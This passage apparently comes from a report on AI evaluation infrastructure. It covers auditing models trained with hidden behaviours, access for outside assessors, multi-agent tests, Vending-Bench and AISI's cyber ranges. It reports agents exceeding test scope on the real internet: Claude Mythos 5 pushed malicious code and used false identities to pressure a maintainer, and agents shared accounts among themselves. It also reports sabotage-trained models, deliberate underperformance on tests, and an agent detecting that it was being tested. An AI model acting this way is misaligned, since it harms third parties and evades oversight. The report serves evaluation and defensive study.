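An author could express this as an Inspect task, with each planted model as a sample, the investigation as the solver, and the comparison with the true behaviour as the scorer. The fit would be slightly awkward because Inspect is designed to test one model throughout, but here the target changes with every sample. The score would also measure the investigating agent and its tools, not the target.

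| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to replies, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

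The three best tools don't read activations. Tools that do were useful mainly on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Steering towards honesty sometimes made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

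White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. When one model was trained to be sceptical of specific laws on AI, the agent found this planted behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, raised this to 8, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. But two of the tools that only sent varied prompts found it 15 times.

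Activations may still be useful, since the investigating agent often used its tools badly and a more capable one might get more out of them. The planted behaviours also mostly show up in what the models write, which favours tools that work with text. Models that deliberately do badly on tests may be harder to identify without access to internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors without that access failed to do so. However, planting a behaviour by narrow training tends to leave clear traces in the activations. This should have helped the white-box tools, but they still performed worse.

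Planted models can also help auditors interpret a real audit that finds nothing. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit would detect it with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

0.2(1 − *d*) / (0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8)

The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest. A clean audit would reduce the 20% probability to about 11% at the higher rate, but only to about 16% at the lower one. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden objective would resemble, so a clean audit can't yet provide much reassurance about a model that conceals its behaviour well.

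AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because the agent has to make ten guesses whether or not it has found anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models for comparison. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared both harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. The sample is also tiny, so the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate starts at 44%, and the interval for the false alarm rate goes up to 66%.

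An open-ended audit can therefore be scored when somebody has planted an answer in the model for the auditors to find, and the score then measures how well the auditors did. For a new model, a written report is useful if it covers what the auditors looked for, what they found, and how well the same methods work on models with planted answers. Inspect can store the transcripts behind such a report, but its overall score has no obvious meaning for an audit of a new model.

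### Access to closed models

A company decides how deeply outsiders can examine its closed model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations. De facto white-box access lets an assessor run any process on the model but not copy its weights, and white-box access has no restrictions. They count steering and sparse autoencoders among the grey-box methods, so a company could permit much of the work described above without handing over its model.

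In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that most outside assessments were still black-box, and that assessments on a company's premises would be best but were not yet feasible. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to host outside assessors, though reading activations is a small part of what they have announced.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access may not include reading activations, since a company may well restrict that even among its own staff.

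Access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That assessment measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and didn't examine a model's internals. But an audit based on activations could easily have the same problem, because details of how a model works may help competitors.

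OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for several of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out the terms of its own assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access described in the terms |
|---|---|---|
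| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
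| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts |

Only Goodfire's terms explicitly mention internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. METR's terms mention sampling from checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. Sampling normally means having the model generate text, although access to a checkpoint could in principle include its activations.

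Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can request more during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access" for its six people over four months. Several researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that this access falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

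Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model misses risks from earlier versions that a company uses internally. It also lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the weaknesses of such testing. Outsiders therefore have a good reason to want access to activations, because a probe might detect that a model recognises a test even when the model never mentions it.

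For closed models, the resources view explains much more than the steering view. Without permission, an outside team could not read a closed model's internals even with perfect software. For large open models, the software was a serious obstacle, and vLLM-Lens has removed a good part of it. On the steering view, teams would neglect white-box audits because text-based tests are easier to build. That may be happening, but the AuditBench results suggest that a team could also prefer text-based tools because those tools currently find more.

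Better software might still make companies more willing to grant access. In the vLLM-Lens example, the raw activations are sent to the evaluation process, where the probe runs. A company worried about leaks could instead run an assessor's probe on its own servers and return only the scores, which are far smaller and reveal much less about the model. The assessor would still need a way to train the probe, such as sending the company labelled conversations, and assurance that the company had run it on the right model. Inspect could handle the returned scores without any change, since they would be ordinary numbers.

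## Tests with several agents and open-ended environments

A white-box audit examines one model closely, but some risks may appear only when several AI agents interact. For example, trading agents might fix prices, or two agents might persuade a third to drop its objections to a bad plan.

People use "multi-agent" for two different kinds of test. In one, the agents work on a shared task and are scored as a team. In the other, each agent has its own aims, and the agents cooperate, compete or deceive one another in a shared world. A team fits into an Inspect solver about as well as a single agent does, but a shared world is harder to fit because it isn't obvious what counts as a sample or whom the score describes.

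### Teams of agents

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether a model could run a simulated vending-machine business for months. They built the agent in Inspect. The main agent does office work, such as emailing suppliers, while a sub-agent does jobs that would need a person or robot in real life, such as stocking the machine and collecting cash.

They wrote and published an extension called *multiagent-inspect* to connect the two. It gives the main agent tools to get descriptions of the available sub-agents, send a sub-agent an instruction and run it, and ask it afterwards what it did. Inspect handles the whole team as one solver, and the score is the final value of the business.

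Even this simple arrangement caused a small problem with the records. Backlund and Petersson's chart of tool use leaves out the sub-agent's calls, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems hardly ever to have checked what was in the machine. The transcripts show that it did check, through the sub-agent. This is a mild example of a problem Emde and colleagues had complained about, that Inspect makes it hard to record separately what each agent did.

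A team's score also doesn't show which member made a mistake. In one run, the main agent wrongly believed an order had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock goods that weren't there. Knowing which member erred matters little if the whole team runs on one model. If a team mixes models, the tester would have to swap them one at a time to find out what each contributes, and three roles with four candidate models give 64 possible teams.

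### Several targets in Petri

Petri, the automated auditor that runs inside Inspect, normally tests one target at a time. In 2026, a team outside Meridian Labs extended it to several targets. In the developers' example, three agents of equal rank have to agree on a sensitive decision, such as whether to release some information. The auditor checks whether the third agent gives in once the other two agree, and whether any agent manipulates the others.

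1. The dataset contains one seed file. As well as describing the scenario, the file can specify the number of agents and who may talk to whom.
2. The solver starts four concurrent processes, one for the auditor and one for each target. With *N* targets, there are *N* + 1 processes.
3. Each target has its own channel to the auditor, made of two one-way message streams. No channel connects two targets directly.
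4. The auditor chooses a target with `select_target()`, sends it a message or an invented tool result, and waits for the reply. It uses `route_message()` to pass a message from one target to another.
5. The audit ends when the auditor stops it or after a set number of turns, 40 in the example. A separate judge then scores each target.

The developers reused Petri's channels, judge and transcript viewer, along with Inspect's command line and logs. They rewrote the part that runs the processes and added the two new tools, the rules about who may talk to whom, and new instructions for the auditor. To test another scenario, a user only has to change the number of agents and the path to the seed file. The extension is better evidence for the flexibility view than Petri itself, because Petri's maintainers also help develop Inspect. But Petri already handled message passing between an auditor and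 a target, so the extension doesn't show how much work it would take to start from Inspect alone.

Only one agent is active at a time, and the auditor decides which. This rules out tests that depend on timing. Two targets can't edit a file at the same moment or race to claim a resource, and a fast agent can't act several times while a slow one is still thinking. Some simultaneous choices are still possible, such as in a sealed-bid auction, where the auditor could ask each target privately for its bid and then announce all the bids.

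Adding targets also leaves fewer turns for each one. If each turn activates one target, 40 turns give three targets about 13 turns each, but ten targets only four.

Every message between targets passes through the auditor, which could change the outcome by rewording or delaying one. The example's seed file contains instructions for the auditor to relay messages faithfully and not steer the discussion. A researcher who finds that the third agent gave in should still check that the messages it received match the ones the others sent.

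Rolling back a conversation, one of Petri's most useful features, is also more complicated with several targets. If the auditor rewinds one target to an earlier point, another target may already have received a message that is no longer in the first target's history. The extension makes rollback optional, and the example turns it off.

The example produces a set of scores for each target but none for the group. The most important result may be the decision that the three agents reach together, since agents that each behave reasonably could still reach a bad decision. An Inspect task can have several scorers, so an author could add one for that decision.

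### Changes to Inspect in October 2026

The extension avoids many technical problems by having its targets take turns. Agents that work at the same time need more support from the framework, and AISI made several relevant changes to Inspect in October 2026.

| Date | Change | Why it matters with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | New `swarm_controller` and `swarm_channel` registry types | Unclear so far |
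| 19 October | Agents running at the same time in one sample keep separate tool state | One agent's use of a tool no longer interferes with another's |
| 21 October | Working time includes work done while another process waits | A waiting agent no longer hides the work of a busy one |
| 25 October | An unexpected error in a background sub-agent makes the sample fail | A team can't get a normal score after losing a member this way |
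| 31 October | A sandboxed agent that reaches its own limit stops without ending the sample | The other agents can continue |

Separating tool state is probably the most important of these. A tool may store data between calls, such as the contents of a to-do list. If two agents share that data, one could overwrite the other's list, and the second agent would appear forgetful because of a fault in the software. AISI lists the separation as a breaking change, so authors may have to update existing tests.

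The swarm types are harder to interpret. A registry type is a category of component that Inspect can find by name, as `@task` makes a test available on the command line. Adding a type doesn't add any components, so the swarm types aren't evidence that Inspect can run a swarm. Their names suggest a component that manages a group of agents and another that carries the agents' messages, but AISI doesn't explain their purpose in its changelog. They may belong to a separate package, since on 31 October AISI reserved another type, `range_goal`, for a separate package called inspect_ranges. No public package seems to use the swarm types yet.

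The other changes show that Inspect's developers are adapting it to concurrent agents. They also mean that someone who built a test with concurrent agents in September could have run into any of these problems, and the score might not have shown a mix-up between two agents' tools.

### Worlds, agents and interactions

Some software is built to study groups of agents rather than individual models. *SWARM*, a research framework that simulates such groups, is meant to find failures that appear only when many agents interact, even if each is safe alone. Its introductory example has three agents, one of them deceptive. Researchers can also use it to test rules for the group, such as audits and sanctions.

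The basic unit in *SWARM* is an interaction between agents, whereas in Inspect it is a sample that one model attempts. An interaction is a natural unit for studying deception, since deception requires at least two parties. But counting interactions also makes it easy to overestimate the evidence. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a test with 20 simulated worlds of ten agents has 900 pairs but still only 20 worlds.

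Suppose a team runs those 20 worlds and records whether each agent agrees to fix prices, which gives 200 yes-or-no results. If one agent proposes a deal, others in its world are more likely to join, so suppose results within a world have a correlation of 0.5. As with test questions about a shared passage, this correlation increases the variance of the average, here by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 results then carry about as much information as 200/5.5 ≈ 36 independent ones.

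If half of the agents agree to fix prices, the standard error based on 200 results is 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 43% to 57%. The correct standard error is 8.3 points, which widens the interval to 34% to 66%.

Adding agents to each world barely helps. With *k* worlds, *n* agents in each and a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent observations is

*kn* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

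As *n* grows, this approaches *k*/*r*. With 20 worlds and a correlation of 0.5, it can never exceed 40.

| Worlds | Agents per world | Agents in total | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 73 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 133 |

Worlds with two agents, as in the last row, test something different from larger worlds, even though they look like the most efficient use of 200 agents. For example, price-fixing may be much easier between two sellers than among ten. A team should therefore choose a realistic world size first, then run as many worlds as its budget allows.

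In Inspect, the simplest solution is to treat each world as a sample and score it by the share of agents that agreed. Inspect's ordinary standard error is then based on 20 values, which is correct if the worlds are independent. An analyst could still introduce the mistake later by pooling the agents' individual results from the logs. The 20 worlds also need to be different scenarios, because Inspect would average 20 epochs of one seed file into a single value.

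Competition can also make the average useless. If ten agents compete for one contract and exactly one wins each time, the success rate is 10% in every world, whatever models the agents run on. The standard error is zero, but the average doesn't measure ability. To measure it, the team would have to put different models into the same world and compare how often each one wins.

### A business simulation with no finish line

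*Vending-Bench* is also open-ended, because there is no point at which the agent has succeeded. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It researches products, emails suppliers, waits a few days for deliveries and sets prices. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies and estimates each product's usual price and sales, and how strongly customers react to price changes. A program then calculates daily sales, adjusting for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adding random noise.

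A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours and used about 25 million tokens, so testing one model took roughly 125 million.

The score is the agent's net worth at the end: its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at the wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most successful run ended with no more cash than it started with, because the model kept buying new products when it already had plenty in storage. Someone who doubted that this stock would sell would give the run a much lower score.

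The stopping point also affects the result. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, so 2,000 messages cover more days for some models than for others. A model that often checks its stock and email has fewer days to make money. OpenAI's o3-mini lasted longest, at 222 days. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending agents, *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, which should make the comparison fairer.

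The models in the original study are long out of date, but their results show how misleading an average can be in such a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, at $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But only three of its five runs ended above the initial $500, and the worst ended at $476. These figures imply that the three profitable runs averaged about $3,375 and the other two lost at most $24 each, so $2,218 doesn't describe either group well. Five runs are also too few to establish that the model was better than the person, because the standard error of the average would be about $700 even if the three profitable runs had been identical.

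The scores also don't show how strange the failures were. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model failed to stock the machine, announced that the business was closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the daily fee. *AutoVend* notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Some newer benchmarks therefore also measure progress during the run, or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

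*Vending-Bench 2* also has an Arena version, in which several agents each run their own machine and compete in a shared, open-ended environment. A model's profit there depends on how strong its rivals are, so results against different rivals can't be compared directly.

The original simulation seems to have worked well in Inspect, with one fairly small extension. Most of the design work went into the simulated economy. Its designers would have had to decide how customers react to a price rise and what unsold stock is worth whichever evaluation framework they used.

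### Grading without a success condition

A simulation of an office or a small society may produce only a transcript, unlike a business simulation, which ends with an amount of money. A judge model or a person then has to decide how well the agents behaved. Chandwani and Gupta (2026) face this problem in *Beyond Binary Correctness* with long office tasks, where success depends on the organisation's goals and the quality of the work along the way. They give judge models grading criteria based on expert knowledge. This should make the grades more consistent, though the judge can still misread a long transcript.

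Judges' mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that agents deceive each other in 2% of transcripts, and that a judge model catches 90% of these cases but also flags 5% of the harmless transcripts. It will flag

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

of all transcripts, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. Running more simulations doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

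If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result. With a flagged share *m*, a detection rate *c* and a false alarm rate *f*, the true rate is

(*m* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In this example, the formula gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, *f*. A team that estimated *f* at 4% would get 3.1%, and one that estimated it at 6% would get 0.8%. To measure *f* to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,800 harmless transcripts. This would take 300 hours at ten minutes each, and a run of several million tokens takes much longer than that to read properly.

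People would have far less work if they read only the flagged transcripts. Out of 1,000 transcripts, they would read 67 and find 18 real cases of deception. The judge would miss two others. For most safety purposes, 18 confirmed examples are probably more useful than a corrected percentage.

METR has found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly but getting harder to measure. METR's updated tests include more open-ended tasks. Models still fall short on two of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers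 judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

This difference gives the steering view some support. Newsroom America explains that models are easiest to train by reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. A framework can also grade those tasks automatically, so a team that runs mostly automatic tests will tend to measure models on the kind of work they do best, and may overestimate how well they do elsewhere. But a team that writes its own scripts has the same reason to prefer automatic grading, because human graders are expensive whichever software it uses.

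METR's evaluation-design task also shows how a strict human standard can hide progress. If reviewers find every design useless, a nearly useful design gets the same result as a hopeless one, so the test can't show whether a new model came closer than the last. Reviewers could instead rank a mix of designs by people and several generations of models, without knowing who or what produced each one. The ranking could show improvement well before any model produced a design that METR would use.

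## Tests that need their own machines and networks

The simulated vending-machine business exists almost entirely as text, so an ordinary computer can run it. A test of whether a model can break into a company's network needs something much closer to a real network, with servers, user accounts and security software. Somebody has to design those machines, keep them running and control what the model can reach outside them.

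### When one container is not enough

A container has its own files and programs but shares the core of its operating system with the computer that hosts it. This makes containers quick to start, but a Linux host can only run Linux containers. Many company networks depend on Windows, so a realistic copy of one needs virtual machines, each with a complete operating system. Virtual machines are also harder to break out of, which matters more as models get better at hacking. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

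AISI started with public capture-the-flag challenges, then began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and that most lacked the monitoring a real defender would have. AISI wanted a mix of operating systems, realistic connections between machines, and defensive software.

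Sometimes the only problem is the number of samples. Suppose a test has 500 samples that each take an hour and need 4 gigabytes of memory. A laptop with 32 gigabytes could run at most eight at once and would take about 63 hours. A cluster of computers that ran 100 at once would finish in five hours.

Other tests need live internet access because a human attacker would have it. This is easy to switch on, but it exposes real people to whatever the model does.

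### Inspect's sandbox interface

Inspect handles all these environments through one interface. A sandbox provider is the code that connects Inspect to a particular kind of machine. It has to create the environment for a sample, run commands in it with `exec()`, transfer files with `write_file()` and `read_file()`, and remove everything afterwards. A solver can use the same operations whether the machine is a local container or a rented computer in a data centre.

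Inspect comes with Docker support. AISI also lists packages for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many computers; EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines; Modal, a cloud service that starts containers on demand; and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines on a team's own servers.

| Provider | Maintainer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Part of Inspect | One or several Linux containers on a single computer |
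| Kubernetes | AISI | Containers spread over a cluster, so many samples can run at once |
| EC2 | AISI | A full virtual machine without buying hardware |
| Modal | Meridian Labs | Many containers at once without maintaining a cluster |
| Proxmox | AISI | Virtual machines on the team's own hardware, which can include Windows |

The interface is small, which makes new providers fairly easy to write, but it covers only commands and files. A test's author has to use the provider's own format to specify which machines can connect to each other or reach the internet, and has to collect any alerts from their security software separately.

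Providers also have to keep up with changes to Inspect. On 28 October 2026, AISI changed how Inspect reads and writes files, so that a read no longer has more privileges than the user it acts for. Other providers had to update their own versions of `read_file()` and `write_file()`. Until they did, Inspect rejected any file request that named a user. As a result, a team recording a human baseline on Kubernetes under a named user would get a warning and lose the terminal recordings.

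The change improved security, and AISI fixed several other weaknesses that month. From 14 October, Docker sandboxes could no longer change folders on the host computer unless the author allowed it. A fix the next day stopped Inspect from unpacking agent-controlled archives onto the host, where they could fill its disk. Teams that write their own scripts would have to find such problems themselves, so a shared framework has an advantage here.

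### Five layers of infrastructure

The Engineering Playbook that UK AISI released in June 2026 divides the infrastructure behind its evaluations into five layers. Inspect is mainly the first.

| Layer | What it covers | What Inspect contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Running and scoring reproducible tests | Nearly everything |
| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the work | The sandbox interface and some providers |
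| Connect | Auditing an organisation's calls to model companies and controlling their cost | Connections to the companies, logs and limits for each sample |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power, and a way to deploy applications | Very little |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale hosting for the largest open-weight models | A connection to the server that hosts the model |

Most of this table matters to an institute with dozens of researchers, though a researcher who runs a question-answering benchmark on a laptop can ignore it. For example, the institute needs to know who sent which requests to a model with its safeguards switched off, and it can't rely on every test author to keep track.

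A team using lm-evaluation-harness or its own scripts would also need the missing layers, so their absence isn't really a fault in Inspect. But it helps explain why a team that knows Inspect well may still struggle to run a large evaluation. UK AISI published the Playbook partly so that others can adopt individual pieces instead of building everything themselves.

### Hawk, a platform built around Inspect

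METR has published its own solution to part of the problem. METR's *Hawk* runs Inspect evaluations on cloud computers:

1. A researcher writes a configuration file that names the tasks, agents and models.
2. Hawk creates isolated pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes manages, and supplies the credentials for the model companies.
3. It streams the logs while the evaluation runs, so the researcher can follow along.
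4. It imports the results into a PostgreSQL database and provides a website for browsing them.
5. It can then run Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts, on the finished attempts.

Hawk covers parts of the Isolate, Connect and Run layers, while the test itself is still an Inspect task. METR could add a whole platform without replacing the framework, which is some support for the flexibility view. The size of that addition also suggests how much Inspect leaves out.

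Hawk is now free to use, so the next team doesn't have to start from nothing. Each team still needs its own deployment and someone to maintain it. For an organisation that runs evaluations every week, this is much better than writing a platform. A university group with one experiment might spend longer maintaining Hawk than writing the test. Hawk also doesn't include a simulated company to attack, so teams still have to build the hardest part of a cyber range themselves.

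### Two ranges and a larger budget

In a study published in March 2026, AISI tested seven models on two custom-built ranges. The Last Ones requires 32 steps to take over a company network, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. Although AISI created Inspect, it needed outside specialists for these ranges. It credits the security company SpecterOps with designing and building them, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

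Models got further with 100 million tokens per attempt than with 10 million, just as more tokens helped on AISI's narrower hacking tasks. On a cyber range, though, the extra tokens may also make each attempt occupy a copy of the whole network for much longer.

The number of steps in a test is a poor guide to its difficulty. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It completed Cooling Tower, which has less than a quarter as many steps, in only three of ten. No earlier model had completed Cooling Tower.

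On a long range, a small improvement in a model's reliability can also raise its completion rate sharply, which can look like a sudden leap in ability. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of 32 steps and can't retry a failed one, it completes the range 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 98% per step, it completes the range 52% of the time. Counting the steps completed gives a steadier measure, as it did in the biology trial.

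Ten attempts is also a very small sample. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones three times out of ten. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 31% to 83% for the newer version and 11% to 60% for the earlier one, so the difference could easily be luck. With a benchmark of short questions, a team would run more samples, but every attempt at The Last Ones needs a fresh copy of the network.

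### A setup error on the hardest range

AISI's next ranges were harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes one that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

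OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three models ran without their cyber safeguards.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve runs of that length would total about 185 hours, but AISI tested the model over four days, or 96 hours. AISI must therefore have run at least two copies of the network at once, and probably more. At the median price, model use for all 12 runs cost about $2,000, which is very little compared with the cost of five months of work by security specialists.

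However, a mistake in the range's network settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work towards from outside. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a route through the network on their own. The runs are strong evidence about the later part of that route but much weaker evidence about getting into the network.

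More runs wouldn't have helped, because the same mistake affected all of them. The 95% Wilson interval for 12 successes out of 12 is 76% to 100%, but it only reflects chance differences between runs. With 1,000 runs the interval would have been much narrower, but the test would still have measured something slightly different from what was intended.

The result remains impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the head start didn't make the task trivial, and the comparison between the models is still fairly sound. The next version will have separate tests for a model that starts outside and one that already has a foothold, which should show how much the error mattered.

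The infrastructure also led AISI to deliberately turn off some defences, which made the range easier. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI disabled a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well with nested virtualisation, where one virtual machine runs inside another. The range also had no staff responding to the attack, so the test can't show whether a model would have escaped notice.

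Inspect could not have caught the faulty network setting on its own, because its sandbox interface has no description of which connections the author meant to allow. An author could add a short script to the starting machine that, before each run, tries every connection that should fail and stops the evaluation if one succeeds. Inspect could easily run the script, but only somebody who knows the network can list the connections it should try.

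AI models may be able to help with these checks. AISI had several models spend two weeks looking for mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform, and the models found several real problems. A team could do the same with a new range before testing anything on it.

### When the test reaches the real internet

Zero Energy had no internet access, but another AISI evaluation did, and in July 2026 some of its agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted an existing range and a new one. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the companies' cyber filters.

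In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

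These actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, so these figures can't be read as rates of misbehaviour. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Separate sandboxes couldn't prevent this because the agents had open internet access and could leave things there for each other.

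No agent broke out of its sandbox. The isolation worked as AISI had configured it, and the configuration allowed far too much.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it stopped the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring specifically for the evaluation. Some of the prompts were wrong and led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But better prompts alone might not have prevented the incident, since some agents went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed.

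Other developers have had similar problems. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

### Could a framework have prevented the incident?

Tests that deliberately remove a model's safeguards should state clearly what the model must not do, which takes little effort, but they shouldn't depend on the model's willingness to follow those instructions. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), said that the agents went beyond their assignment but broke no explicit prohibition. Out-Law, a legal news service, likewise notes that nobody had told them what was off limits online.

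Inspect has features that could help. It can require approval before a tool runs, and in October 2026 AISI added several functions for "sentinels", monitors that can follow a sample while it runs. Such a monitor might have flagged the problem days earlier. It would have to distinguish attacks on the practice network, which the test is meant to elicit, from attacks on anyone else. The destination of the traffic is probably the best clue, but a monitor that reads only the agent's commands may not detect it.

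Approving commands has a similar weakness, because one approved command can start a program that makes thousands of connections. The most reliable control is therefore outside the agent's machine, in the network equipment that filters traffic.

AISI's agents needed to download tools, and many of those tools are published on GitHub, where the most serious actions took place. A list of permitted websites that included GitHub might not have been enough to prevent those actions. It would be safer to provide a local copy of the necessary tools, or to use a filter that permits downloads but blocks posts and messages. Either takes work to maintain, and an agent may need a tool that nobody thought to include.

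AISI is now adding finer network controls to its ranges and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It also now requires a reason to grant internet access, which had been the default for its cyber ranges. The new requirement is a change of policy more than of software. A framework can keep access off until somebody requests it, but in July somebody had done so for reasons that seemed sensible at the time.

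Removing internet access altogether, as Anthropic did, is simpler and safer, but it may understate what a model could do for a real attacker. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, which suggests that this effect is sometimes small. For studying misbehaviour, a simulated internet may work better than a real one. By September, AISI was using simulations to test whether models would carry out unsanctioned attacks on software projects, and found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

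A simulation needs to be convincing, and isolating it doesn't ensure that. In another AISI experiment, an agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent work, despite AISI's initial precautions. An agent that learns this much may well conclude that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

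### Where the remaining work goes

The sandbox interface lets a test connect to unusual machines. Once somebody has written a provider for Proxmox, every later test can use it with Inspect's solvers, limits and logs. Even if a new provider took a month to write, a team would do that work only once.

Most of the other work goes into the range and the platform around it. A new range needs its own design, security review and checks, and it may not stay useful for long. Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, though AISI had expected it to remain difficult for some time. If a harder replacement also takes five months, even perfect software for connecting it to Inspect would save little of that time.

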